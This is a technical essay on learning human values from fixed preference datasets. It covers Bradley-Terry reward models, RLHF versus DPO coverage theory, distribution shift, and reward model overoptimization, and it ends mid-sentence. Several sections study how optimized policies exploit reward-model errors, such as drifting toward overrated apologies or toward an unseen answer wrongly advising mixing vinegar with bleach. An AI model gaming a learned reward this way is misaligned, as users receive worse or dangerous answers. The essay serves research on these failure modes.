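# Learning diverse human values from fixed preference datasets: coverage limits, distribution shift, and online and consensus-based alternatives

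## How a reward is learned from stored comparisons

In preference training, developers teach a language model which answers people prefer. The model has already learned to predict text from a very large corpus, and usually to follow instructions as well. Developers collect judgments about which of two answers to the same prompt is better, then adjust the model to produce more answers like the better ones. These judgments often come from a static preference dataset, which is a stored set of prompts, candidate responses, and human or AI choices between those responses. Developers add nothing to this dataset during training.

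The values that a preference dataset is meant to convey can conflict. A fuller answer may be both more helpful and more dangerous, and two people may choose differently between the same two answers. How much of that conflict the model learns depends on how training uses each comparison, so this section follows one comparison from start to finish.

### From a choice to a score

Suppose the prompt is "Which cleaning products should I never mix?" The model produces two responses. One lists six combinations and names the gas each gives off. The other tells the reader to follow the labels and keep bleach away from everything else. A labeler picks the list. The dataset gains one record, $(x, y_w, y_l)$, which contains the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one.

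That record omits much of what the labeler thought. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes early work in which labelers marked the strength of their preference on an 8-point scale, but developers reduced each rating to a binary signal before training on it. The record also doesn't show whether either response was good on its own. The labeler preferred the list to the short warning, but both could be poor.

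To turn choices into numbers, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model. Each response has a reward $r(x,y)$, a single number, and the chance that a labeler prefers one response to another is a logistic function of the difference in reward:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

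If the list's reward is 1 higher than the warning's, the formula gives $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$, so labelers should pick the list about 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The gap therefore measures how reliably people choose one response over the other, not how much the choice matters to them. A trivial improvement that everybody notices gets a larger gap than an important one that leaves labelers unsure.

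Only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt matter. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy, so the reward scale has no natural zero. The assumption also excludes circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A), as *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) points out.

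Nobody observes the rewards, so developers fit a reward model to the recorded choices. This is typically a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs one number. Over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

The loss on a pair is small when the reward model already scores the preferred response well above the rejected one. The loss is 0.31 if the model scores the list 1 point above the warning, and 1.31 if it scores the list 1 point below. Training then adjusts the parameters, which also changes the scores of every response that resembles these two. This pair alone doesn't determine which resemblances matter. The labeler may have liked the list's detail, its length or its frankness about danger, and the record fits all three explanations equally well.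 Distinguishing between them requires other records in which those features do not all favor the same response.

### From the score to a trained model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train the language model to score well on the reward model. They treat the language model as a policy $\pi$, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, and keep it near the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model as it stood before preference training:

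$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

In words: take a prompt, let the current policy answer it, score the answer, and subtract a charge for drifting away from the starting model. The charge is the KL divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

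which is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the policy puts its probability on responses that the reference policy would rarely give. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of drift. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for charging it: the reward model is accurate only near the responses it learned from, and without the charge the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, offer a good example of such a collapse. A policy that does nothing but maximize a safety reward tends to stop answering questions.

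This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Say the reference policy gives the list and the warning equal probability, and the list has a reward 1 higher. With $\beta = 1$ the trained policy favors the list by $e$ to 1, about 2.7 to 1, and so reproduces the 73% at which labelers chose it. With $\beta = 0.1$ the odds become $e^{10}$ to 1, roughly 22,000 to 1. A preference that more than a quarter of the choices went against has become a near certainty in the model's behavior, and the only thing that changed was a setting chosen by the developer.

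Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches for the same solution without a separate reward model. Write $h_\pi(x,y) = \log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the log-ratio, which measures how far a policy has raised the probability of a response above its starting level. Solving the last equation for the reward then gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big(h_{\pi^*}(x,y) + \log Z(x)\big).$$

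The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels as soon as the Bradley-Terry formula takes the difference between two responses. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(h_\pi(x,y_w) - h_\pi(x,y_l)\big)\Big)\Big].$$

For each response in a stored pair, DPO computes the log-ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy. Training then widens the difference between the preferred response's log-ratio and the rejected one's. Both log-ratios start at zero, so every pair starts with a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order get the largest updates.

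DPO uses the same comparisons and Bradley-Terry assumption as RLHF, so it removes the separate reward model without adding any information. The two methods can still produce different models in practice. The DPO loss constrains only the gap between the two responses in a pair, and Lambert notes that the probabilities of both often fall during training, with the rejected response's falling faster. The lost probability moves to other responses, possibly ones that no labeler saw.

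### Where new information can enter

The word "online" often causes confusion in this literature because people use it for both new responses and new judgments, so three arrangements need separate names. An offline method, such as standard DPO, updates the policy using only stored responses and stored labels. RLHF usually uses on-policy sampling, meaning it trains on responses the current policy has just generated, but it scores them with a reward model fitted to the stored labels. Developers can also collect fresh labels during training by asking people or an AI judge to compare the newly generated responses.

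| Arrangement | Responses used for training | Source of the judgments | New human information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline method | Stored | Stored labels | None |
| On-policy sampling with a stored-label reward model | Newly generated | Scores extrapolated from stored labels | None |
| On-policy sampling with fresh labels | Newly generated | New choices by people or an AI judge | Only if people do the judging |

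Song and colleagues, *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) and many other papers call RLHF "online" even when its reward model is trained on stored labels. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) use the word the same way in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, but stress that the reward model is trained on the same dataset as the offline method. Even if the policy writes a million new answers about bleach, the reward model grades them all using what it learned from the old choices. Tang and colleagues' finding that online methods do better than offline ones is therefore evidence about sampling new answers, and cannot show that asking people for new comparisons would help.

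Other work, including that of Xiong and colleagues and *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), uses "online" only for methods that collect new labels. *BPO* (2024) calls a method online if it trains on samples from intermediate versions of the model, and on-policy only if the samples always come from the current version. *Large Language Model Post-Training*, by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), is probably the clearest, because it separates where the responses come from and whether the dataset is fixed.

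Xiong and colleagues describe a process for collecting fresh labels. In each round, developers update the policy on all the data gathered so far, sample new prompts, draw two responses to each, ask for a preference and add the results to the dataset. The teams behind early versions of Claude (Anthropic's model) and Llama 2 (Meta's) ran roughly weekly cycles of this kind with human labelers. The Llama 2 team also used stored data, starting with about 1.5 million open-source comparisons and keeping them in the dataset throughout.

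An AI judge adds information from its own training that the stored comparisons lack, but that information does not come from the people whose values are being learned. AI judges also have their own biases. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) reviews evidence that they favor longer responses and outputs from their own model family.

### Two meanings of "diverse values"

"Diverse values" may mean that one person cares about several things, or that several people care about different things. For several objectives, the usual notation replaces the single reward with a vector, $\mathbf{r}(x,y) = (r_1(x,y), \dots, r_K(x,y))$, with one entry for helpfulness, say, and another for harmlessness. Developers then pick weights $w_k \ge 0$ that sum to 1 and train on the weighted sum:

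$$J_w(\pi) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\mathbb{E}\big[r_k(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, use this form and represent each user by a weight vector. Someone who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness gets $(0.75, 0.25)$, though Kim and colleagues caution that the resulting policy may still behave differently from what that person intended. One possible reason is that more consistent labels produce larger gaps on the Bradley-Terry scale, which can give an objective more influence than its weight implies. If labelers are mildly inclined to find the list more helpful (a gap of 1) and nearly unanimous that the warning is safer (a gap of 4), the weighted sum is $0.75 \times 1 - 0.25 \times 4 = -0.25$, so the warning gets the higher reward.

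The Pareto front is the set of available outcomes where one objective can't be improved without worsening another. A weighted sum of the objectives can't necessarily select every outcome on the front. Suppose, ignoring the KL penalty, that three policies have average helpfulness and harmlessness of $(10,0)$, $(0,10)$ and $(4,4)$. All three are on the front because none beats another on both objectives. But for any weights that sum to 1, one of the extreme policies scores at least 5, while the balanced policy scores 4. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) uses the term convex hull for the policies that some weighted sum does select. Choosing between the two extreme policies by coin flip averages $(5,5)$, which beats the balanced policy on both objectives. This may not satisfy a user who wants every answer to be moderately careful, because each answer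 would still come from one of the extremes.

With several people, each person $j$ has their own reward function $r_j(x,y)$. If everyone agrees on how helpful and how harmful each response is and they differ only in the weights, this reduces to the multi-objective case, $r_j = \sum_k w_{jk} r_k$. But two labelers can care equally about harm and disagree over whether naming toxic gases causes or prevents it, and reweighting a shared harmlessness score cannot express that disagreement. The people indexed by $j$ also have to be chosen. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that a claim to represent diverse preferences has to specify whose preferences define success, since a whole population, a country and a subgroup are different targets even when the figures come from one survey.

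### Why developers keep the data fixed

The most obvious reason to use stored comparisons is cost. Lambert estimates that getting the most out of human preference data costs hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. He describes a fairly small contract, at around half a million dollars, in which the vendor delivers weekly batches over six weeks and the buyer expects to discard much of the early data. Vendors also schedule specialist labelers weeks ahead, so a team that finds a gap in its data cannot quickly order more. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise cites the expense of querying human raters during training.

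A team can reuse stored comparisons in any number of training runs. DPO on stored pairs needs no reward model and no sampling during training, so experiments are quick. Lambert judges that DPO and its relatives are "a hair behind" reinforcement learning in controlled comparisons, but reports that developers of leading models still use them extensively because they are simple and allow fast iteration on the data.

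A fixed dataset also makes results reproducible, because two teams can run different algorithms on the same judgments and attribute any difference in results to the algorithms. Outsiders with access can audit the data by counting the prompts about medicine or religion and reading what the labelers preferred. Such audits remain largely theoretical for human data. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model had been released with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

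Stored comparisons also avoid exposing the public to a half-trained policy. To collect fresh labels from ordinary users, the developer must show them that policy's answers, and some of its answers to questions about bleach or self-harm will be bad.

The cost argument is weaker than it used to be, because AI labels are cheap and most of the popular datasets for DPO-style training now contain AI judgments. Some use no judge. Lambert reports that the developers of the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 took the preferred responses from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a model in the same family with 0.6 billion. Such pairs may teach a lot about competence, but they don't record anyone choosing between values. Human comparisons are still the direct evidence of those choices, and they remain expensive.

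A static preference dataset can fail to teach diverse values in four ways. It may lack the responses that the trained policy later produces, so their rewards have to be guessed. Its candidate responses may all take the same side on values that divide people, so choices between them can't reveal the disagreement. It may contain no good example of some balances between objectives that users want, such as an answer about bleach that is both complete and careful. Or the choices may record the disagreement, but training may merge them into a single reward that represents no particular person's values.

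## Responses that the dataset does not contain

A preference dataset usually contains two responses to each prompt. The trained policy can produce an enormous number of others, and training gives each a probability even though no labeler has judged it. The potential harm depends on how often the policy produces responses that the source of the data rarely or never produces.

The ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\mu(y\mid x)$ measures coverage of responses, where $\pi$ is the policy and $\mu$ is the source distribution that supplied the stored responses. If the policy gives an answer 20% of the time and the source gives it 2% of the time, the ratio is 10. If the source never gives that answer, the ratio is infinite.

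The largest ratio limits how much an error can grow as the policy moves away from the data. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, state the rule for any error $e(y)$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[e(y)^2\big] \;\le\; \max_y \frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\;\cdot\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[e(y)^2\big].$$

Suppose a reward model has a mean squared error of 0.01 on the source's responses. Its mean squared error on the policy's responses is at most 0.1 if the policy is never more than 10 times as likely as the source to produce a given response. If the policy can produce responses that the source never does, the error has no such limit. Collecting ten times as many comparisons from the same source will cut the error on the source's responses roughly tenfold, but it won't change how likely the source is to produce each response.

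### Global, local and single-policy coverage

Theorems differ in which policies they require the data to cover. Song and colleagues assume that the stored responses come from the reference policy, so $\mu = \pi_{\text{ref}}$, and define the two strongest coverage requirements as follows.

Global coverage means that one constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ bounds the ratio for every policy and every response. These policies include ones that always give the same response, so the reference policy must give each possible response a probability of at least $1/C_{\text{glo}}$. A language model gives every string of tokens some probability, so $C_{\text{glo}}$ is finite. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{235}$ strings of 50 tokens, and the least likely of them has a probability of at most about $10^{-235}$. The constant is therefore at least about $10^{235}$, which makes any guarantee that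 depends on it worthless in practice.

Local coverage requires a bounded ratio only for policies within some KL divergence $\varepsilon_{\text{kl}}$ of the reference policy. The constant $C_{\varepsilon_{\text{kl}}}$ depends on $\varepsilon_{\text{kl}}$ and is never larger than $C_{\text{glo}}$. Single-policy coverage is weaker still, requiring a bounded ratio for only one policy, normally the best one.

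### What DPO and RLHF each need

Song and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF need different amounts of coverage, although both start from the same comparisons and the same objective and many researchers have treated them as equivalent. They judge a policy by $J(\pi)$, the KL-penalized objective from the previous section with the true human reward $r^*$ in place of the learned one. The best policy, $\pi^*$, maximizes $J$. For DPO, the theorem concerns the accuracy of the reward that the policy implies, $\beta\,(h_\pi(x,y) + \log Z(x))$, where $h_\pi$ is again the log-ratio.

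| | DPO | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Human choices | Bradley-Terry model with one bounded reward $r^*$ | Same |
| Stored responses | Samples from the reference policy | Same |
| Form of the problem | One prompt, one complete response | Same |
| Accuracy on the reference policy's responses | Implicit reward has mean squared error at most $\varepsilon_{\text{dpo}}$ | Reward model has mean squared error at most $\varepsilon_{\text{reward}}$ |
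| Limit on the learned reward | None | Between $-R'$ and $R'$ for every response |
| Policy training | Follows from the definition of the implicit reward | Finds the exact optimum for the learned reward |
| Coverage | Global | Local, with $\varepsilon_{\text{kl}} = 2R'/\beta$ |
| Bound on $J(\pi^*) - J(\pi)$ | $O\big(C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{dpo}}}\big)$ | $O\big(C_{\varepsilon_{\text{kl}}}\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{reward}}}\big)$ |

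The $O(\cdot)$ omits a constant factor. Both proofs first bound the shortfall in $J$ by an average error in the reward gaps between responses from the best policy and responses from the trained one. The rule about ratios then converts this into an error on pairs from the reference policy. Each response in the pair contributes a factor of $C$, so the squared error grows by a factor of up to $C^2$ and its square root by up to $C$.

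RLHF gets the smaller constant because a bounded reward model limits how far the trained policy can drift from the reference policy. With rewards between $-R'$ and $R'$, the KL divergence between the trained policy and the reference policy is at most $2R'/\beta$, so the data only have to cover policies within that limit. Developers commonly bound rewards by clipping or normalizing them. DPO's implicit reward is unbounded because the logarithm of a probability ratio can be arbitrarily large.

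Even a modest $C$ greatly weakens these guarantees. With $C = 100$ and a squared error of 0.01, the bound is 10 times the hidden constant, which is more than the range of many reward models. Reducing the bound to 0.1 times the hidden constant would require a squared error of $10^{-6}$.

### A counterexample with three responses

The results so far show that global coverage is enough for DPO. To show that it is also necessary, Song and colleagues construct a policy whose implicit reward is accurate on the data but whose value is $-\infty$.

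Suppose the question about cleaning products has three possible answers. The first lists dangerous combinations, the second tells the reader to follow the labels, and the third wrongly recommends adding vinegar to bleach. The reference policy gives them probabilities $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$, so the third never appears in the data. Let $\beta = 1$, and let the true rewards of the first two be $0.405$ and $-0.693$. Labelers then prefer the first answer to the second 75% of the time, and the best policy is $(0.75, 0.25, 0)$.

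Now suppose that training ends with implicit rewards that are 0.1 too low on both stored responses, at $0.305$ and $-0.793$. The mean squared error on the data is only 0.01. But these rewards fix the policy's probabilities, with $Z$ held at its correct value of 1:

$$\pi(y_1) = 0.5\,e^{0.305} \approx 0.679, \qquad \pi(y_2) = 0.5\,e^{-0.793} \approx 0.226.$$

These probabilities add up to 0.905, so the remaining 0.095 must go to the only other response, the one about vinegar. The reference policy gives that response zero probability, so the KL divergence is infinite and $J(\pi) = -\infty$.

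The DPO loss does not discourage this, because it depends only on the gap between the implicit rewards of the two stored responses. The ratio $0.679/0.226$ is the same 3 to 1 that the best policy has. A policy with probabilities $(0.075, 0.025, 0.9)$ would also have the same loss, but it would fail the accuracy condition because its implicit rewards are 2.3 too low. The theorem therefore assumes more about DPO's accuracy than the loss can guarantee, and DPO still fails under that assumption.

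Unlimited data would not solve the problem. Identity preference optimization (IPO) replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, which is smallest when the log-ratios of the two responses differ by a fixed amount. Song and colleagues show that even a policy that exactly minimizes IPO's expected loss can put probability on the third response, because this loss, like DPO's, determines only the ratio between the first two.

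RLHF avoids this problem because it computes the KL penalty on the policy's own samples. Once the policy starts recommending vinegar, some samples contain the recommendation and the penalty applies. DPO is derived from the same KL-penalized objective, but it enforces the penalty only on responses in the dataset.

The infinity depends on a probability of exactly zero, which language models don't assign. If the reference policy instead gives the vinegar answer a probability of $10^{-20}$, the KL divergence of the bad policy is about 4.2, and $J$ is about $-4$, compared with 0 for the best policy. One reader in ten still gets dangerous advice, and the loss is still large, though finite, for an error that doesn't show up in the data.

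### How far the KL penalty protects RLHF

A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee a small ratio. In the last example, a policy could give the vinegar answer a probability of almost 5% and still have a KL divergence of at most 2 from the reference policy. Its ratio on that answer would be about $5\times 10^{18}$. Local coverage therefore requires a reasonably small constant, which a limit on the KL divergence alone doesn't ensure. For this reason, Song and colleagues conjecture that RLHF needs more than single-policy coverage.

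*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gets a better result by considering only policies that RLHF could return. The exact solution multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the ratio of each response's probability under the solution to its reference probability lies between $e^{-1/\beta}$ and $e^{1/\beta}$. The policy that gives 5% to the vinegar answer is inside the KL neighborhood, but it isn't optimal for any reward in that range.

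Data covering the reference policy therefore also cover every policy that RLHF might return, and fitting an ordinary reward model is enough. Earlier guarantees under single-policy coverage relied on pessimism, which means scoring responses by a cautious lower estimate of reward where the data are thin. This largely answers the worry behind the conjecture, but the number of comparisons that Wu and colleagues require grows rapidly as $\beta$ shrinks, because it includes the factor $\frac{6}{\beta}e^{2/\beta+1}$. This factor is about 120 when $\beta = 1$ and about 80 billion when $\beta = 0.1$, so the theorem offers no practical assurance to a developer who trains with a weak penalty.

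A reward model with a small average error can still distort the trained policy if it greatly overrates a rare response. The following example is adapted to RLHF from one in the appendix to Song and colleagues' paper, which makes a different point about DPO. Suppose the reference policy gives a response once in 10,000 samples, and the reward model overrates it by 10 points. This adds only $10^2/10^4 = 0.01$ to the mean squared error. If the response's true reward is about average and $\beta = 1$, its weight in the trained policy is $10^{-4}\times e^{10} \approx 2.2$, against about 1 for all other responses together, so the trained policy gives it 69% of the time.

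### When models generalize correctly to unseen responses

The counterexample treats the three responses as unrelated, so a judgment about one carries no information about another. But a language model represents responses through features that many of them share, so a comparison between two answers changes its scores for every answer with similar features.

Song and colleagues illustrate this with a linear example. Give each response two features, which could be the share of the text that urges caution and the share that gives specifics:

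$$\phi(y_1) = (1, 0), \qquad \phi(y_2) = \left(\tfrac12, \tfrac12\right), \qquad \phi(y_3) = (0, 1).$$

The reward is a weighted sum of the features, the reference policy gives each response a probability of one third, and the data compare only $y_1$ with $y_2$. Let the true weights be $(1, 10)$, so that the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10. (The paper prints the weights as $(10, 1)$, which would make the unseen response the worst of the three, but its conclusion that training should favor that response requires the reverse order.)

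Labelers choose $y_2$ over $y_1$ about 98.9% of the time, so training fits a reward gap of 4.5 between them. Going from $y_2$ to $y_3$ changes the features by the same amount in the same direction, so the model correctly predicts a further gain of 4.5. With $\beta = 1$, the trained policy gives $y_3$ a probability of 98.9%, $y_2$ about 1.1% and $y_1$ about 0.01%. The policy has improved, although both responses in the dataset have become much less likely. The probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses often fall during DPO training, and this does not by itself mean that training has failed.

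Shared features also allow a weaker definition of coverage. The ratio for $y_3$ is infinite because the data never contain it. But the data contain both of its features in different proportions, so a measure based on feature directions is finite. This measure is $\phi(y)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi(y)$, where $\Sigma$ is the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ over the stored responses. If $y_1$ and $y_2$ appear equally often, it equals 2 for each of them and 10 for $y_3$. The unseen response is therefore harder to predict than the stored ones, but not impossible to predict. Jiang and Xie describe several such measures, the weakest of which requires the data to cover only the average features of the policy's responses.

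The prediction is correct only because the true reward is a weighted sum of those two features. If $y_3$ were instead so specific that it amounted to instructions for making a toxic gas, and its true reward were $-5$, the stored comparisons between $y_1$ and $y_2$ would be the same, and the trained policy would still give $y_3$ 98.9% of the time. Extrapolation can also fail when some feature of the new responses never varies in the data, because the comparisons contain no information about its weight.

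Two simulations by Song and colleagues show both outcomes:

- The first has 100 responses with 16 shared features and a reward that is linear in them. The data consist of 10,000 comparisons among the first 50 responses, and the best response is not one of those 50. Under both DPO and RLHF, the probability of the preferred stored responses fell while that of the unseen best response rose.
- The second has 500 unrelated responses with random rewards between $-10$ and 10, and the data cover only half of them. DPO again moved probability to unseen responses, but this time it had no information about which of them were good.

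A real language model is somewhere between the two. It has shared features, but it learned them from text, so developers can't simply list them and check that the model relates them to human judgments correctly. Extrapolation is probably reliable for a quality such as fluency, which varies throughout most datasets and is judged in much the same way everywhere. It is less reliable where a quality people like in moderation becomes harmful in excess, as with detail about dangerous chemicals.

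### Comparisons have to cover differences

Even a dataset that contains every response can leave their rewards undetermined. Suppose four answers, A, B, C and D, are equally good. One model writes A and B, another writes C and D, and developers draw both responses in each pair from the same model. Labelers compare A with B and C with D many thousands of times. Adding 5 points to the rewards of both C and D changes none of the predicted choices, so the data cannot rule it out. If the reference policy gives the four answers equal probability and $\beta = 1$, the trained policy would then choose C or D 99.3% of the time.

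Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define coverage so that it captures this. For a candidate reward function $r$, write the error in the gap between two responses as

$$\Delta_r(y,y') = \big[r^*(y) - r^*(y')\big] - \big[r(y) - r(y')\big].$$

Their coefficient compares this error on the responses that matter with the error on the stored pairs:

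$$C_r = \max\left\{0,\; \sup_{r}\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{tar}},\,y'\sim\mu_{\text{base}}}\big[\Delta_r(y,y')\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{(y,y')\sim\text{data}}\big[\Delta_r(y,y')^2\big]}}\right\}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{tar}}$ is the policy that the developer hopes to match, $\mu_{\text{base}}$ is a baseline distribution of responses, and the supremum is taken over all reward functions that the model could represent. The baseline is necessary because comparisons only show how much better one response is than another, not the reward of a single response. In the example with four answers, the added 5 points produce a large error between A and C but none on the stored pairs, so the denominator is zero and coverage fails completely.

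The coefficient can also be much smaller than the corresponding probability ratio. If the baseline is the distribution of one side of the stored pairs, $C_r$ is at most the square root of the largest ratio between the target policy and the distribution of the other side. $C_r$ is zero when the target policy is the same as the baseline, and Zhan and colleagues use this to show that their pessimistic method does at least as well as the baseline, apart from sampling error. Compared with any other target policy, the method's shortfall is proportional to $C_r$ and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving the shortfall takes four times as many comparisons.

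Another factor in their bound comes from the labels. When the reward gap between two responses is large, nearly every labeler makes the same choice, so the labels give little information about the gap's size. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 5 produces 99.3% agreement and a gap of 10 produces 99.995%, and distinguishing the two would take hundreds of labels on the same pair. The factor in the bound is about 22 if reward gaps never exceed 3 and about 22,000 if they can reach 10. A pair that compares an excellent answer with a terrible one may therefore cover the right responses and still give a poor estimate of the difference in reward.

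### A later analysis of DPO and its relatives

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, appear to contradict Song and colleagues' finding that DPO needs global coverage. They analyze DPO, IPO and several variants as ordinary loss-minimization problems, and prove that the trained policy approaches a benchmark policy if the data cover just that policy, a condition called single-policy coverage. For DPO under the Bradley-Terry model with the usual reference policy, the benchmark is $\pi^*$.

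Two differences explain most of the disagreement. The first is that Agarwal and colleagues measure success by $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi)$, which is small when the trained policy still gives the responses that the best policy gives. In the three-response counterexample this divergence is 0.1, even though $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is infinite. That result may satisfy a developer who cares about what the model does 90% of the time, but it should not satisfy one who cares about rare dangerous answers.

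They also assume that every policy under consideration gives each response at least some fixed minimum probability. This includes the benchmark policy, so data that cover it in the sense of a bounded ratio must also give every response some probability. Single-policy coverage therefore becomes a form of global coverage. The feature-based version of the condition is weaker and is probably the more useful part of the result for language models.

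Besides coverage, the analysis considers the shape of the loss. DPO's logistic loss flattens as the gap between the two log-ratios widens, so a policy can have nearly the lowest possible loss and still be far from the benchmark. IPO's squared loss has the same curvature everywhere. To test the effect of this difference, Agarwal and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts with each loss, and had Gemini 1.0 Ultra compare its summaries with those of the initial model. Quality rose at a similar rate with both losses, but with DPO it peaked after about 2,000 training steps and then collapsed, while with IPO it stayed high. By the end of training, the average gap between log-ratios was about 73 for DPO and under 5 for IPO, and DPO had reduced the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected summaries almost to zero.

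This is good evidence that the choice of loss affects how far an offline method drifts from its data. It is weaker evidence about coverage, because every run used the same dataset. The squared loss also doesn't supply judgments missing from the data, so IPO fails in the three-response example just as DPO does.

### How much of this applies to language models

Treating a complete response as a single action is less of a simplification than it sounds, because only the text so far changes while a model writes, and the model itself determines that text. But the ratio for a complete response is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the policy makes each of 200 tokens 1.1 times as likely as the source of the data does, the ratio for the whole response is about 190 million. At 1.005 times per token, it is only 2.7. Small changes in style can therefore lead to very poor coverage of long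 answers, at least by this measure.

Covering each step separately is not enough when labelers compare whole sequences. Zhan and colleagues construct problems where the data cover every step well but whole sequences badly, and prove that no algorithm can guarantee a small shortfall from step-level coverage alone, however many comparisons it has. Conversations are harder still, because a user's second message depends on the model's first answer, so a new policy changes the prompts as well as the responses. The one-step theorems of Song and colleagues and Wu and colleagues don't apply to this case.

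The assumption that stored responses come from the reference policy also often fails, because many teams train on public datasets of responses written by other models. The KL penalty then keeps the policy close to the reference policy, while the reward model is accurate near the other models' responses. To account for this, Wu and colleagues include a separate factor in their bound, which is larger when the data cover the reference policy poorly. When this factor is large, the trained policy can stay close to the reference policy and still produce responses far from any that labelers judged.

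The negative results also describe only what could happen. Song and colleagues prove that some policy consistent with the data is disastrous, but they don't show that training tends to find it. DPO's wide use suggests that training often avoids such policies. Still, the theorem establishes that low error on stored comparisons can't rule them out, so developers have to look at the responses that the trained model produces.

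All of these guarantees also assume a single reward function. If people have different reward functions, each person has a different best policy, and data that cover one person's best policy may barely cover another's. If a dataset covers only gentle warnings, the policy trained on it may be close to ideal for people who prefer them, but the guarantees don't extend to someone who wants blunt ones. And if labelers disagree about the same pair, perfect coverage only makes the estimate of their combined reward more precise.

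## Distribution shift when the learned reward is optimized

Every record in a preference dataset depends on the prompts that developers chose, the responses that some model wrote, and the people who compared them at the time. The probability of a record therefore has three factors:

$$\rho(x)\;\times\;\mu(y_1,y_2\mid x)\;\times\;P_{g,t}(y_1\succ y_2\mid x),$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts, $\mu$ is the distribution of response pairs, and $P_{g,t}$ gives the choices that a group of people $g$ makes at time $t$. Distribution shift means that at least one factor is different when developers optimize or deploy the model.

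| Shift | Cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | Training moves the policy away from the stored responses | Answers become three times as long as any in the data |
| Prompts | Users ask about things that the dataset leaves out | Questions about pool chemicals, when the data cover kitchen cleaners |
| People | Annotators and users judge differently | Annotators like long lists, while users want one clear warning |
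| Time | Values change after collection, or the system changes them | A poisoning case in the news makes people want more caution |

A shift in prompts or responses doesn't change how people judge, so a good enough reward model could still predict their judgments. Judgments do change when the people or the time are different, so a reward model that perfectly predicts the judgments of annotators in 2024 can be wrong about users in 2026.

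### How optimization finds the reward model's errors

Training itself shifts the policy toward responses that the reward model overrates. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Suppose 2% of the reference policy's answers contain an apology and the reward model scores each of these 0.5 points too high. This error hardly affects the reward model's accuracy on stored pairs, because few of them contain an apology.

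During training, the policy writes a batch of answers, and the reward model scores the few with apologies slightly too high. The update makes apologies slightly more likely, so the next batch contains more of them and gains more reward from the same error. No labeler sees the new answers, so the error is not corrected. With a KL coefficient of $\beta = 0.1$, training continues until the odds of an apology have grown by a factor of $e^{0.5/0.1} \approx 148$, and about 75% of answers contain one.

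Some disappointment is unavoidable whenever anyone selects on a noisy score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the case where the learned score is the true reward $X$ plus independent, normally distributed noise $Z$. A response that scores $s$ points above average is then, on average, better than average by

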